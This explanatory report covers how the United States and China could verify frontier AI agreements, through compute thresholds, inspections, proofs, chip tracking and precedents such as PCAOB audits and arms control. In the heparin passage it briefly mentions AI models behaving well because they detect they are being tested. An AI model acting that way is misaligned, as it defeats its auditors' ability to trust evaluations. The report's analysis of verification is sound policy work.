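*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how goals that nobody can inspect, such as "responsible AI development", can become "concrete, checkable claims". The twelve researchers, from the United States, China and Europe, published the paper on 24 November through the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that brings Chinese and Western scientists together. They divide the methods of checking into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They see the three as complementary and note that the methods vary in maturity. The tools that other researchers have worked out in detail fit fairly well under these headings.

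Suppose the United States and China share the modest goal of not being surprised by a far more powerful model from the other. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) proposes that each side declare in advance any training run that uses more than an agreed amount of computation on listed types of chip. Developers could still carry out the runs they declared. Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, thinks such a deal is plausible only while neither government expects a small lead to become permanent.

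To define the rule, the two governments must still decide which chips count, whether to treat a training run split between sites as one run, whether to include the extra training that adapts a finished model, and where to set the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that only four set a threshold. Those four would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. The lowest limit comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

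Baker and colleagues split the checking of any such rule into four questions:

- Did each declared run happen as the developer described it?
- Did it meet whatever conditions the agreement sets, such as a safety test?
- Did the known data centres do anything else on a large scale?
- Are there large data centres that the inspectors don't know about?

A state that wants to cheat will do so on the question that inspectors answer worst. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations on three of the questions and 20% on the fourth, the agreement offers roughly 20% protection. A state could also stay just under the limit in two places at once and exceed it overall, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at about half the overall threshold.

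Some invented numbers show what inspectors would be looking for. Suppose a declared data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 2×10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. It performs

100,000 × 2×10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6×10²⁶ operations.

A hidden site with 2,000 of the same chips, running at the same utilization, performs about 1.2×10²⁵ operations in the same time. The table shows how long each site would need to reach four possible thresholds.

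| Threshold (operations) | Where it appears | Declared site, 100,000 chips | Hidden site, 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Ban in the draft treaty | 3.5 hours | 7 days |
| 10²⁵ | EU presumption of systemic risk | 35 hours | 72 days |
| 10²⁶ | California's and New York's laws | 14 days | 2 years |
| 10²⁷ | Highest proposed ban | 145 days | 20 years |

Inspectors could ignore the hidden site if the threshold were 10²⁷, but at 10²⁴ the site would break the agreement a week after it was switched on. A government that wants a strict limit therefore also needs a way to find small data centres.

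### Oversight: inspectors, witnesses and intelligence

Oversight means that people inspect sites or ask questions. The inspected state supplies a list of its data centres and chips, the companies' records, and access to staff. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed. They argue that such access can often substitute for unfinished technical tools. Counting chips wouldn't show what they had computed, so inspectors would also have to go through the records.

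The other side would learn where the sites are, how big they are, and probably much more. Daley warns that a monitor could work out how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

How often inspectors need to visit depends on their chance of catching a violation. Suppose a state declares 50 sites, one of which is breaking the agreement. Inspectors visit five at random each quarter and always recognise a violation when they see one. In any quarter, they have a 10% chance of visiting the violating site and a 90% chance of missing it. The chance of missing it four times running is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so they have a 34% chance of finding it within a year and a 57% chance within two years.

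These figures are illustrative and sensitive to the assumptions. If inspectors recognised only half the violations they saw, the chance of detecting a violation within a year would fall from 34% to 19%. With perfect recognition, they would have to visit 22 sites a quarter to raise it to 90%. If the violating site isn't among the declared 50, the chance is zero however many declared sites they visit.

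Timing matters as much. In the earlier deterrence example, a cheater who kept its new model had to face a 33% chance of being caught to be deterred, so 34% is just enough. But a 90-day training run ends after one round of inspections, so unless the site keeps evidence of what it did, inspectors get only one 10% chance of catching the cheater.

Witnesses can report on sites that aren't on any list. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially read parts of what their employer has told inspectors, and having them meet inspectors regularly in person so that nobody can keep them away unnoticed. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests rewards modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also offer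 asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which is probably the more important incentive for someone living under the government they would expose.

A violation is harder to hide when more people know about it. Suppose that each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 300 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 95%, while with 30 it is 26%. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on the first Gemini, which suggests that a frontier project would once have been hard to keep secret. But a state would choose its people for loyalty, so their decisions wouldn't be independent. AI also does more of the work each month, so a project may need fewer engineers and have fewer possible witnesses. Builders and maintenance staff would still know that a data centre existed.

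Interviews may catch even people who don't want to reveal anything, if their stories fail to match. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. Scher suggests that an official from the interviewed researcher's own country might sit in to guard against misconduct by the interviewers, but this would also discourage the researcher from saying anything awkward. Scher lists polygraphs as a candidate method but notes that scientists have not established that they work for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

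Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit sources, follow payments and photograph suspicious buildings without anyone's consent, and they will do so whether or not there is an agreement. But they can rarely show their evidence. An American accusation based on a secret source would not convince Beijing, or a neutral country that both sides had asked to judge. Oversight is the closest of all the approaches to being ready, but it depends heavily on people's willingness to share what they know.

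### Proof: a result without the secrets

Two balls can show how a zero-knowledge proof works. Suppose you are colour-blind and they look identical to you, but a friend says that one is red and the other green. You put them behind your back, choose whether to swap them, then show them to your friend and ask whether you did. A friend who is bluffing will guess right half the time, so the chance of twenty right answers in a row by luck is about one in a million. After twenty right answers, you have good reason to believe that the balls differ, but you still don't know which one is red.

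The developer of an AI model would first hand over a fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the model. The developer would then run an agreed test and produce a mathematical proof that the model with that fingerprint scored below the danger limit. The inspector would then check the proof without seeing the model. Lawfare, a site on national security law, describes this as a way for the United States and China to verify a treaty without revealing their secrets.

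Dong is right that the mathematics for such proofs already exists. The main obstacle is that producing one takes far more computing power than the calculation it describes. Developers can manage that for a short test on a small model but not for months of training.

Re-running only a sample of the training takes less computing. A developer normally saves copies of a model as training proceeds. An inspector can pick two neighbouring copies, repeat the training between them on a trusted computer, and check whether the result roughly matches the later copy. If the developer divides a run into 1,000 stretches and fakes 50 of them, an inspector who re-runs 60 at random has a 95% chance of hitting at least one fake. If the developer fakes only one, the chance is 6%. Sixty stretches are 6% of the run, which in the example would occupy 6,000 of the same chips for another 90 days. Baker and colleagues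 add that a skilled cheat might build false records that pass a re-run, and that inspectors would need further tests to recognise them.

The trusted computer is itself a problem because whoever runs it has access to the model. Baker and colleagues propose a small computing centre that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and secure the machines so that nobody can fake the results, while the inspected country controls everything that leaves the building. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system in which each side contributes machines that it trusts and the results are cross-checked. American and Chinese officials would then not need to agree on a single supplier, which they might never manage to do.

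Inspectors could also sample a model's everyday answers. *If you can't trust then verify*, a LessWrong post, describes a scheme in which the operator's system gives every output a fingerprint and the inspectors' home office asks to audit particular outputs, thousands of times a day. Because the inspectors choose which outputs to audit, the operator can't clean them up in advance. The operator can see what leaves the building and confirm that the message is too small to carry stolen secrets.

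In principle the other side learns only that the claim passed. Daley points out that a series of confirmations may still show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that an adversary can store the confirmations and analyse them later with better AI. The agreement would therefore have to limit how often inspectors ask and how long they keep the answers.

None of these methods covers work that the developer has not declared. A company could prove everything it said about one run while conducting an undeclared one elsewhere.

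### Infrastructure: what the chips were doing

Infrastructure-based checks start from the hardware. Their main tool is compute accounting, which resembles checking a warehouse's stock by comparing deliveries, sales and what is left on the shelves.

Inspectors count the chips at a site and calculate how much computation they could have done. The operator submits a record of every large job, preferably in encrypted form. The inspectors re-run samples to measure how much computation those jobs needed, and use power meters or other sensors to estimate how much the chips did in total. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of that total, too little is left over for a large secret run.

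At the declared site in the example, the operator reports that the chips ran at 40% of capacity. If they really ran at 50%, the site performed 1.6×10²⁶ more operations than reported, enough for an undeclared run above California's threshold. The inspectors therefore need accurate sensors and a good independent estimate of how fast the declared jobs should have run. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations at this one site, the total error must stay below 16%. For 10²⁵ it must stay below 1.6%, which is much harder with instruments that measure electricity rather than arithmetic. Baker and colleagues accept this and think external sensors suit agreements that can tolerate sizeable errors.

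A second kind of device, the network tap, copies a random sample of the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Both sensors and taps could be added to existing data centres, though the most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign some of the equipment around the chips. Each government would suspect the other of using the devices to spy. Baker and colleagues propose using simple designs that both sides examine, and taking apart a random sample of the devices to check that nothing has been added.

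The chips could also produce records of the work they run. Many already contain a security feature that allows only approved system software to start. That software could sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model. This method records the work directly, so it leaves much less room for error than a power meter. But, like a secure enclave, it relies on a chip that may come from the rival's suppliers. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Fixing a hardware flaw may require replacing the chip, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

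Some measures restrict the chips so that inspectors have less to monitor. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but a very slow link to the outside, with enough capacity to carry answers to users but not for large-scale training. Inspectors would have to check the cabling and keep watching it, but they wouldn't need to read anyone's code. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that, as a last resort, the parties can cut the power to a monitored site and confirm that it stays off.

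How much a rival learns from verification depends on how the system is designed. At best, it learns only whether the figures add up. At worst, it could combine power readings with satellite images, hiring and publications to reconstruct a laboratory's timetable. Daley describes a loop in which a government that fears spying supplies less data, which makes the other side less certain and leads it to ask for still more access. Better analysis can make this worse because it also extracts more secrets from the same readings.

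Most of this technology isn't ready. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research first, although they thought one tamper-resistant processor that attaches to existing chips could be designed and tested in under two years. Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for such devices in 2024, and $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for chip-based mechanisms more generally.

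### Six layers or three approaches

Baker and colleagues sort much the same tools into six layers: chip security features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The first three belong mostly to infrastructure and the last three to oversight. Baker and colleagues have no separate layer for proofs, and instead group the signed certificates with the chips and re-running with the sensors.

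The two schemes also differ in purpose. Baker and colleagues designed each layer to be able to answer all four of their questions by itself once fully built, with the other five as backup. Shih and colleagues call their approaches complementary. That view is more realistic for the next few years, because no technical layer is complete and the layers that depend on people are available but unreliable.

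The layers reinforce one another. A state that wanted to defeat the chip certificates would need engineers to find a flaw or alter a design, and any of those engineers could become a witness. Scher and Thiergart organize their material by policy goal instead (locating chips, ruling out large training runs and confirming that a safety test used the right model). They arrive at a similar mix of methods but put more emphasis on starting with physical access. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, also combines software, hardware and whistleblower protection, and cautions that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

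### Data centres that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as thresholds fall, verification is most likely to fail at hidden facilities. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about ten megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. One program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above ten megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Below that level, the cooling equipment begins to resemble that of hospitals and hotels. The hypothetical hidden site, with 2,000 chips, would be below ten megawatts even if each chip counted as two H100s.

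These findings apply to sites that nobody is trying to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that tried might hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding the larger size would be difficult. They rely on a single open study for the ten-megawatt threshold, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

Sales records can also help check for secret clusters. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unexplained. That would be an upper limit on the size of a secret cluster, not an estimate, but it is ten times the size of the declared site in the example.

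Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several smaller data centres, so a search for a single enormous building could miss the run. Chips also come from few places. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. If that worked, they would need to search for hidden stocks of chips only once, when the agreement began.

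Checking compliance would be harder between the United States and China than the short list of companies suggests. China has its own manufacturer of advanced chips, SMIC, which would have to open its factories to inspectors, and US officials would want to know about chips already smuggled into China. Koopmanschap and Barten do not discuss how each government would check the other's enforcement.

Inspectors must also find a secret run before the state has finished the model and copied it. Daley notes that a later discovery gives them information but no warning. Under a threshold of 10²⁵, they have 72 days to find the run at the hidden site.

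### Rules that counting chips can't cover

A compute threshold doesn't account for better training methods. If researchers find a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, a run that was over the limit drops below it and complies with the agreement. An agreement meant to hold back AI for long would also have to cover research, and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how governments could check that.

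Research leaves much smaller traces than training. Scher cites a study that found that about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations in total. The hidden site in the example could perform that many operations in ten minutes. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips in the world.

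Inspectors have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so people running a secret project would eventually want to test their discoveries at a larger scale, which is easier to notice. Probably tens of thousands of people at most are able to advance the frontier. Scher also expects that making such work a crime would scare off most investors and researchers, and guesses informally that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. This guess applies least to scientists whose own government has ordered them to continue.

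Scher lists 28 possible measures and recommends different ones for different targets. Whistleblowers and intelligence would probably be the best way to discover secret projects. At companies that have declared themselves, an AI system could read the code and experiment logs and tell inspectors only whether it had found something forbidden. Inspectors would have to make sure that it saw everything and that nobody had tricked or corrupted it. They could also review the code of every large training run on monitored chips for unpublished methods. A secret team that made a discovery on a few hidden chips would then have trouble using it on the big clusters, where it would matter most.

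Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem here too, and AI is making it harder. As long as research depends on rare human experts, governments can track them. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a state needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, which leaves fewer experts to track and fewer who might defect. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit can hold indefinitely as chips and methods improve. They see verification as a way to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

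Research controls also carry risks that chip counts don't. A government could use workplace monitoring and prepublication review to suppress legitimate science or political opponents, as Scher acknowledges. American universities would object on those grounds, and Chinese researchers have at least as much reason to worry.

### Where an audit is enough

An audit works best for checking a claim about what a named company did. For wider claims, audit findings are one piece of evidence among several.

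| Claim | What a company audit can settle | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This company tested this model before release | Most of it, unless the company and its government are forging the records together | For high stakes, tamper-evident records and several independent teams |
| This declared run used the stated data and computation | Whether the records are consistent | Re-running samples; chip certificates |
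| This data centre ran nothing else above the threshold | Little | Compute accounting with sensors or taps |
| The country has no undeclared data centre above the threshold | Nothing | Chip tracking, intelligence, whistleblowers |
| Nobody in the country is doing forbidden research | Only what happens at declared laboratories | Whistleblowers, intelligence, review of code on monitored chips |

The rule that every run above a threshold must be declared depends on the middle three claims together. An audit could establish that Anthropic or Alibaba had declared its own large runs. That has some value because a government would find it awkward to organise a secret programme through a company with foreign inspectors in the building. It would have to set the programme up elsewhere, with other staff and chips, which would give intelligence agencies more to find.

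Inspectors will also find ambiguous evidence, such as a site that uses 8% more power than its declared work should require. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown. If the parties agree on these steps beforehand, neither has to choose between ignoring the discrepancy and accusing the other of cheating.

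Politicians have to decide how much doubt about compliance to accept. Opponents of the agreement can always think of a smaller site or a cleverer deception that inspectors might miss, and some of these objections will be sound. Daley recalls that in 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and the Soviet Union offered three, and that neither number came from a seismologist.

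## Earlier cases of rivals accepting outside inspection

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over whether to allow seven inspections or three, and agreed on none. The treaty they signed that year left out underground nuclear tests, the only kind that would have needed inspectors, according to War on the Rocks, an American site on defence policy. Since then, rivals have let each other's inspectors in several times, usually after years of refusing. The case closest to an AI audit involves the United States and China and is still running.

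### American inspectors and Chinese accounting firms

In 2002, after the Enron fraud, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Brundage and colleagues modelled their "auditor of auditors" on it. The PCAOB inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American exchanges, wherever those firms are based. Its inspectors review some of a firm's past audits without redoing the companies' accounts. They read the working papers (the auditor's file of evidence, calculations and notes) and interview staff to judge whether the auditor had enough evidence to sign off on the accounts. The equivalent in AI would be an American body checking the work of a Chinese counterpart to METR, if one existed, rather than testing Alibaba's models itself.

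The audit working papers of a Chinese oil company can contain contracts with ministries or unpublished figures on reserves. Accounting Today's *China removes key hurdle to allow U.S. full access to audits* reports that Chinese rules from 2009 barred anyone from sharing papers drafted in China with foreigners. *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities* (Lee 2022), a law firm's briefing, explains that the rules also required either that Chinese officials lead any inspection on Chinese soil or that foreign inspectors rely on Chinese results. Beijing officials also regarded inspection by a foreign agency as a violation of sovereignty.

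The two sides tried smaller steps first. The Accountant, a trade magazine, reported a plan for each side's inspectors to observe the other side's inspections, which an American board member called "a trust building exercise between regulators". In 2013 they signed a memorandum on sharing information for enforcement cases. In 2016 they agreed on a pilot inspection of one mainland firm. Chinese officials withheld some papers and blacked out parts of others, citing sensitive information and state secrets, and the Americans couldn't finish.

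Meanwhile, American law required the accounting firms to hand over papers that Chinese law barred them from sharing. In 2014 a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, ordered a six-month ban on the Chinese affiliates of the four largest firms for refusing to hand them over. The affiliates settled a year later for $500,000 each.

Secrecy law alone doesn't explain the deadlock. The PCAOB had faced similar laws elsewhere and had reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities, according to its 2021 report, quoted in Flook (2021), *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*. Chinese officials insisted on reviewing the audit papers before the Americans saw them, which would have let the inspected side choose the evidence.

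Congress lost patience in 2020, the year the Chinese coffee chain Luckin admitted to inventing about $300 million in sales. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which Trump signed that December, the SEC must ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB cannot inspect its auditor for three consecutive years, a period Congress later cut to two. The Act penalizes listed companies for Chinese secrecy rules they didn't write, but they could complain about those rules to the Chinese government. In December 2021, the PCAOB formally declared that it could not inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong (PCAOB, 2021). Fifteen of those firms had signed audit reports for 191 listed companies, worth about $1.9 trillion.

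The next spring, Chinese regulators proposed dropping the ban on sharing papers. On 26 August 2022 they signed an agreement that gives the PCAOB sole discretion over which firms and audits it inspects, and lets it read complete papers and interview anyone involved. Inspectors can view some "restricted data" only in a closed setting, but they can keep what they need and pass it to the SEC.

Lee noticed that the two governments described these terms differently. The US government spoke of direct access, while the Chinese securities regulator said that papers would pass through the Chinese side and that its officials would take part in interviews. The regulator also said that working papers generally contain no state secrets, since their purpose is to show whether the auditor did the job properly. This claim suited the regulator, but it was also more or less true, because an auditor can usually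 record having checked a contract without copying out the sensitive parts.

Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Lee took this as a sign that Beijing valued data security more than access to American investors. The companies whose papers were most likely to contain secrets thus avoided the inspections by giving up their listings.

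The first inspections took place in Hong Kong, not the mainland. A PCAOB fact sheet from December 2022 reports that the board sent more than 30 staff for nine weeks to inspect KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They examined eight audits, deliberately including types that Chinese officials had previously refused to open, such as those of large state-owned companies. They also tested the agreement by requesting documents in two batches with separate deadlines, and the Chinese side met both. *China sends regulators to Hong Kong to assist U.S. audit inspection* (Xie, Zhu and Li, 2022) reported that about ten Chinese officials had joined the inspection, so both descriptions of the agreement were partly right. In December the board declared that it had complete access and halted the countdown to delisting.

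The PCAOB (2023) found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits. Such a deficiency means that the auditor signed without enough evidence, not that the company's accounts were false. In 2022, inspectors found such deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). If the Chinese and Hong Kong audits had failed at the same rate, the probability of seven or more failures out of eight would be about 1 in 2,000, so chance is a poor explanation. However, the eight audits were picked for their difficulty, so they are weak evidence about the average audit. The board said that first inspections in other countries had produced similar results.

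In November 2023 the board fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million because staff had shared answers to internal tests on American auditing rules. Williams credited the 2022 inspections with uncovering both cases (*Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB’s Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*). On the same day, Gensler said that inspection access had continued for a second year (*Statement on PCAOB Enforcement Actions Regarding China-based Firms*, 2023).

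The agreement covers only companies listed in the United States. PwC's mainland Chinese firm also audited the main business of Evergrande, a property developer that Chinese regulators later accused of inflating its revenue by about $78 billion. Evergrande's shares traded in Hong Kong, so American inspectors had no right to inspect that audit. Chinese regulators gave PwC a large fine and a six-month ban in 2024.

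The law professors Fried and Groswald Ozery (2024) doubt, in *The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable (HFCA) Act*, that the 2020 Act was worth it. They expect only modest benefits for American investors if inspections continue, and see a substantial chance that China will one day block some inspections. The threat of delisting worked, but carrying it out would hurt the same investors, whose Chinese shares could be bought out cheaply or exchanged for shares listed elsewhere. Fried and Groswald Ozery also note that all 13 companies under China's state-asset commission that were listed in the United States in 2020 have since left.

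American suspicion has revived this year. *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports that in February SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that new PCAOB members would look into whether China was gaming the agreement. In July the new board's first published enforcement order imposed a $60,000 penalty on a Hong Kong firm and one of its accountants, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues First Enforcement Order Since January* (2026). In October Demetrios Logothetis became the first PCAOB chairman to visit the mainland, where he watched the board's inspectors work in Shanghai. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the Americans insisted they had not lowered their standards. The agreement still holds four years after it was signed, despite a trade war and a dispute over AI chips.

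### Missiles and nuclear test sites

Washington and Moscow moved toward inspection slowly. War on the Rocks (2026) compares the new US-China channel for AI incidents with the Cold War's confidence-building measures, such as the 1963 hotline, which Washington used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and a 1972 agreement on avoiding incidents at sea. These measures worked without inspectors but were easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information on its armed forces under one of their successors, the Vienna Document.

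The Soviet Union began accepting actual inspections under Mikhail Gorbachev. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because the Reagan administration doubted that distant seismometers could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. The administration wanted to run a cable down a hole near the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. This method put foreign instruments close to a live warhead, and signals from the warhead might have revealed something about its design.

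The United States and the Soviet Union tried out verification at each other's nuclear test sites before agreeing to rely on it. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Neither side had to accept the other's preferred method in advance, and both could inspect the equipment. By June 1990 the two governments had signed verification rules that allowed both cable and seismic measurements, and the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force that December. Private American scientists had already set up seismometers near the Soviet test site in 1986, by agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

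The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles, 2,692 in total. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The American factory, in Utah, belonged to a private company, Hercules.

During the INF Treaty negotiations, the United States demanded the right to inspect any site at any time. When the Soviets accepted the idea in 1987, the Americans backed away from it because their own agencies and defence contractors didn't want Soviet inspectors to have the same access. A government that demands unlimited access to Chinese AI laboratories should expect China to ask for the same access to American ones, such as Anthropic's.

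Under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and its successor New START, inspectors had to count warheads without learning how they were built. The host could therefore put covers over the warheads that revealed little beyond their number. Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended on schedule in 2001, and the United States left that treaty in 2019 over a Russian missile that it said violated the terms. Russia denied the violation. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

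### Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects on behalf of many governments. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check it with measurements, seals and cameras. The agency defines a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It sets its inspection schedule partly by how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

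Inspections also put commercial secrets at risk, because a glimpse of an enrichment centrifuge can help a competitor or someone trying to build a bomb. In the early 1980s, the countries that used centrifuges agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls at short notice but to restrict what they could look at.

Iraq had accepted IAEA safeguards. The agency's inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, and reported nothing wrong with the material the country had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. With the help of a defector, they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at Tuwaitha. When one team tried to photograph a convoy carrying away the programme's equipment, Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads.

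The agency checked the declaration but failed to ask whether it was complete. Its Additional Protocol of 1997 requires countries that accept it to declare more, including research that involves no nuclear material. It also gives inspectors access to more places, sometimes with a day's notice or less, and lets them wipe surfaces to check for particles that reveal undeclared enrichment. The protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

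Detecting a violation is sometimes easier than stopping it. In 1992, the International Atomic Energy Agency's chemical analysis showed that North Korea had lied about its plutonium. North Korea later expelled the inspectors, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

The United States and China both have agreements with the IAEA, but as recognised nuclear-weapon states they choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection and exclude their weapons. Neither has therefore submitted its most sensitive work to the agency's inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that the agency also helps its members with peaceful nuclear technology, and suggests that an AI agreement could reward members by sharing safe applications. That might persuade countries without a frontier AI developer to join, but it would offer China little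 that its own companies can't supply.

### The weapons laboratories, 1994–1999

American and Chinese scientists have come closest to working together on verification in a programme between their nuclear weapons laboratories. From 1994 Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia exchanged visits with the academy that designs China's warheads. They worked on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, controlling exports, and monitoring a ban on nuclear tests, but neither side inspected the other. In 1998 they jointly demonstrated equipment for tracking and protecting nuclear material at an institute in Beijing.

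Each side had reason to worry about saying too much, since the visitors knew what to listen for. Both sides agreed to the exchanges because neither wanted unsecured nuclear material, and because China had just stopped nuclear testing and was joining a test ban that both would need to monitor.

The programme collapsed in 1999. A congressional committee led by the Republican Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs and criticised the laboratories' security. Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist. Prosecutors charged him with 59 offences, none of them espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling data, and the judge apologised for his detention. American intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained warhead information by spying, but the public record does not show that the information leaked through the exchanges. In the month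 the Cox report came out, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which made the programme even harder for either side to defend.

The United States and China later resumed cooperation on nuclear security, and in 2016 they opened a training centre in Beijing. The scientists' original reason for working together still applied, but it took years to find officials willing to act on it openly.

### Medicine factories

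American and European drug regulators largely accept each other's factory inspections. They first agreed to try this in 1998, but the arrangement took effect for most human medicines only between 2017 and 2019, after each side had assessed the other's inspectorates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no such agreement with China, although China's regulator applied in 2023 to join the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, a group of inspectorates that work to common standards.

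The FDA sends inspectors to Chinese factories, where they look at production lines, laboratory records and sometimes confidential manufacturing processes. Companies let them in because the FDA can stop their products at the US border. Access still depends on the Chinese government, which delayed visas for American inspectors in the early 2010s. In 2024, some German inspectors reportedly declined to travel because they feared arrest under China's widened counter-espionage law.

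In 2008, contaminated heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines, was linked to dozens of deaths in the United States, exposing the limits of this system. The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that supplied the ingredient because it had confused the plant with another that had a similar name. Routine tests also missed the contaminant because it behaved like heparin. The FDA introduced tests that could tell the two apart and opened an office in Beijing later that year. AI auditors face a similar problem when a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested.

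### Which lessons carry over to AI

| Case | What inspectors could count or check | Who owned it | How fast it changed | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Past audits, recorded in files | Private firms, some with state-owned clients | Yearly | Loss of American share listings |
| Missiles and nuclear tests | Missiles, warheads, explosions | States, with some private contractors | Over years | A continued arms race |
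| IAEA safeguards | Kilograms of nuclear material | States and utilities | Over years | Less access to nuclear trade |
| Weapons laboratories | Nothing; scientists shared methods | States | Over years | None |
| Medicine factories | Factories, batches, records | Mostly companies | Months to years | Loss of export sales |
| Frontier AI | Chips and data centres; models can be copied | Mostly companies, plus armed forces | Weeks to months | For China, some foreign customers; for the United States, almost nothing in China |

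Beijing accepted inspections in the accounting case mainly because of the penalty for refusing. More than a decade of talks had produced no complete inspection, and the first came 21 months after Trump signed the Act. Washington has no threat of the same size in AI. It could keep unaudited Chinese models off American cloud services, but developers who give their weights away earn little from many of their users. It already withholds the best chips, so it has more to offer than to threaten. Beijing has even less to withhold because it has approved no American model for use in China. Chinese regulators describe the accounting agreement as reciprocal, but few American companies list in mainland China, so in practice the inspections run one way. Beijing would be reluctant to accept an AI agreement on those terms.

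The departure of the state-owned companies is the more worrying precedent, because a Chinese AI developer that works for the army could stay out of an audit scheme in the same way.

Inspectors have often managed to check a fact without seeing the secrets connected to it. They could inspect missiles while the warheads were covered, and check accounts by viewing restricted data in closed sessions. Secure enclaves allow similar checks in AI tests. Training logs are harder to inspect this way because the entries that show a company is being honest also reveal its methods.

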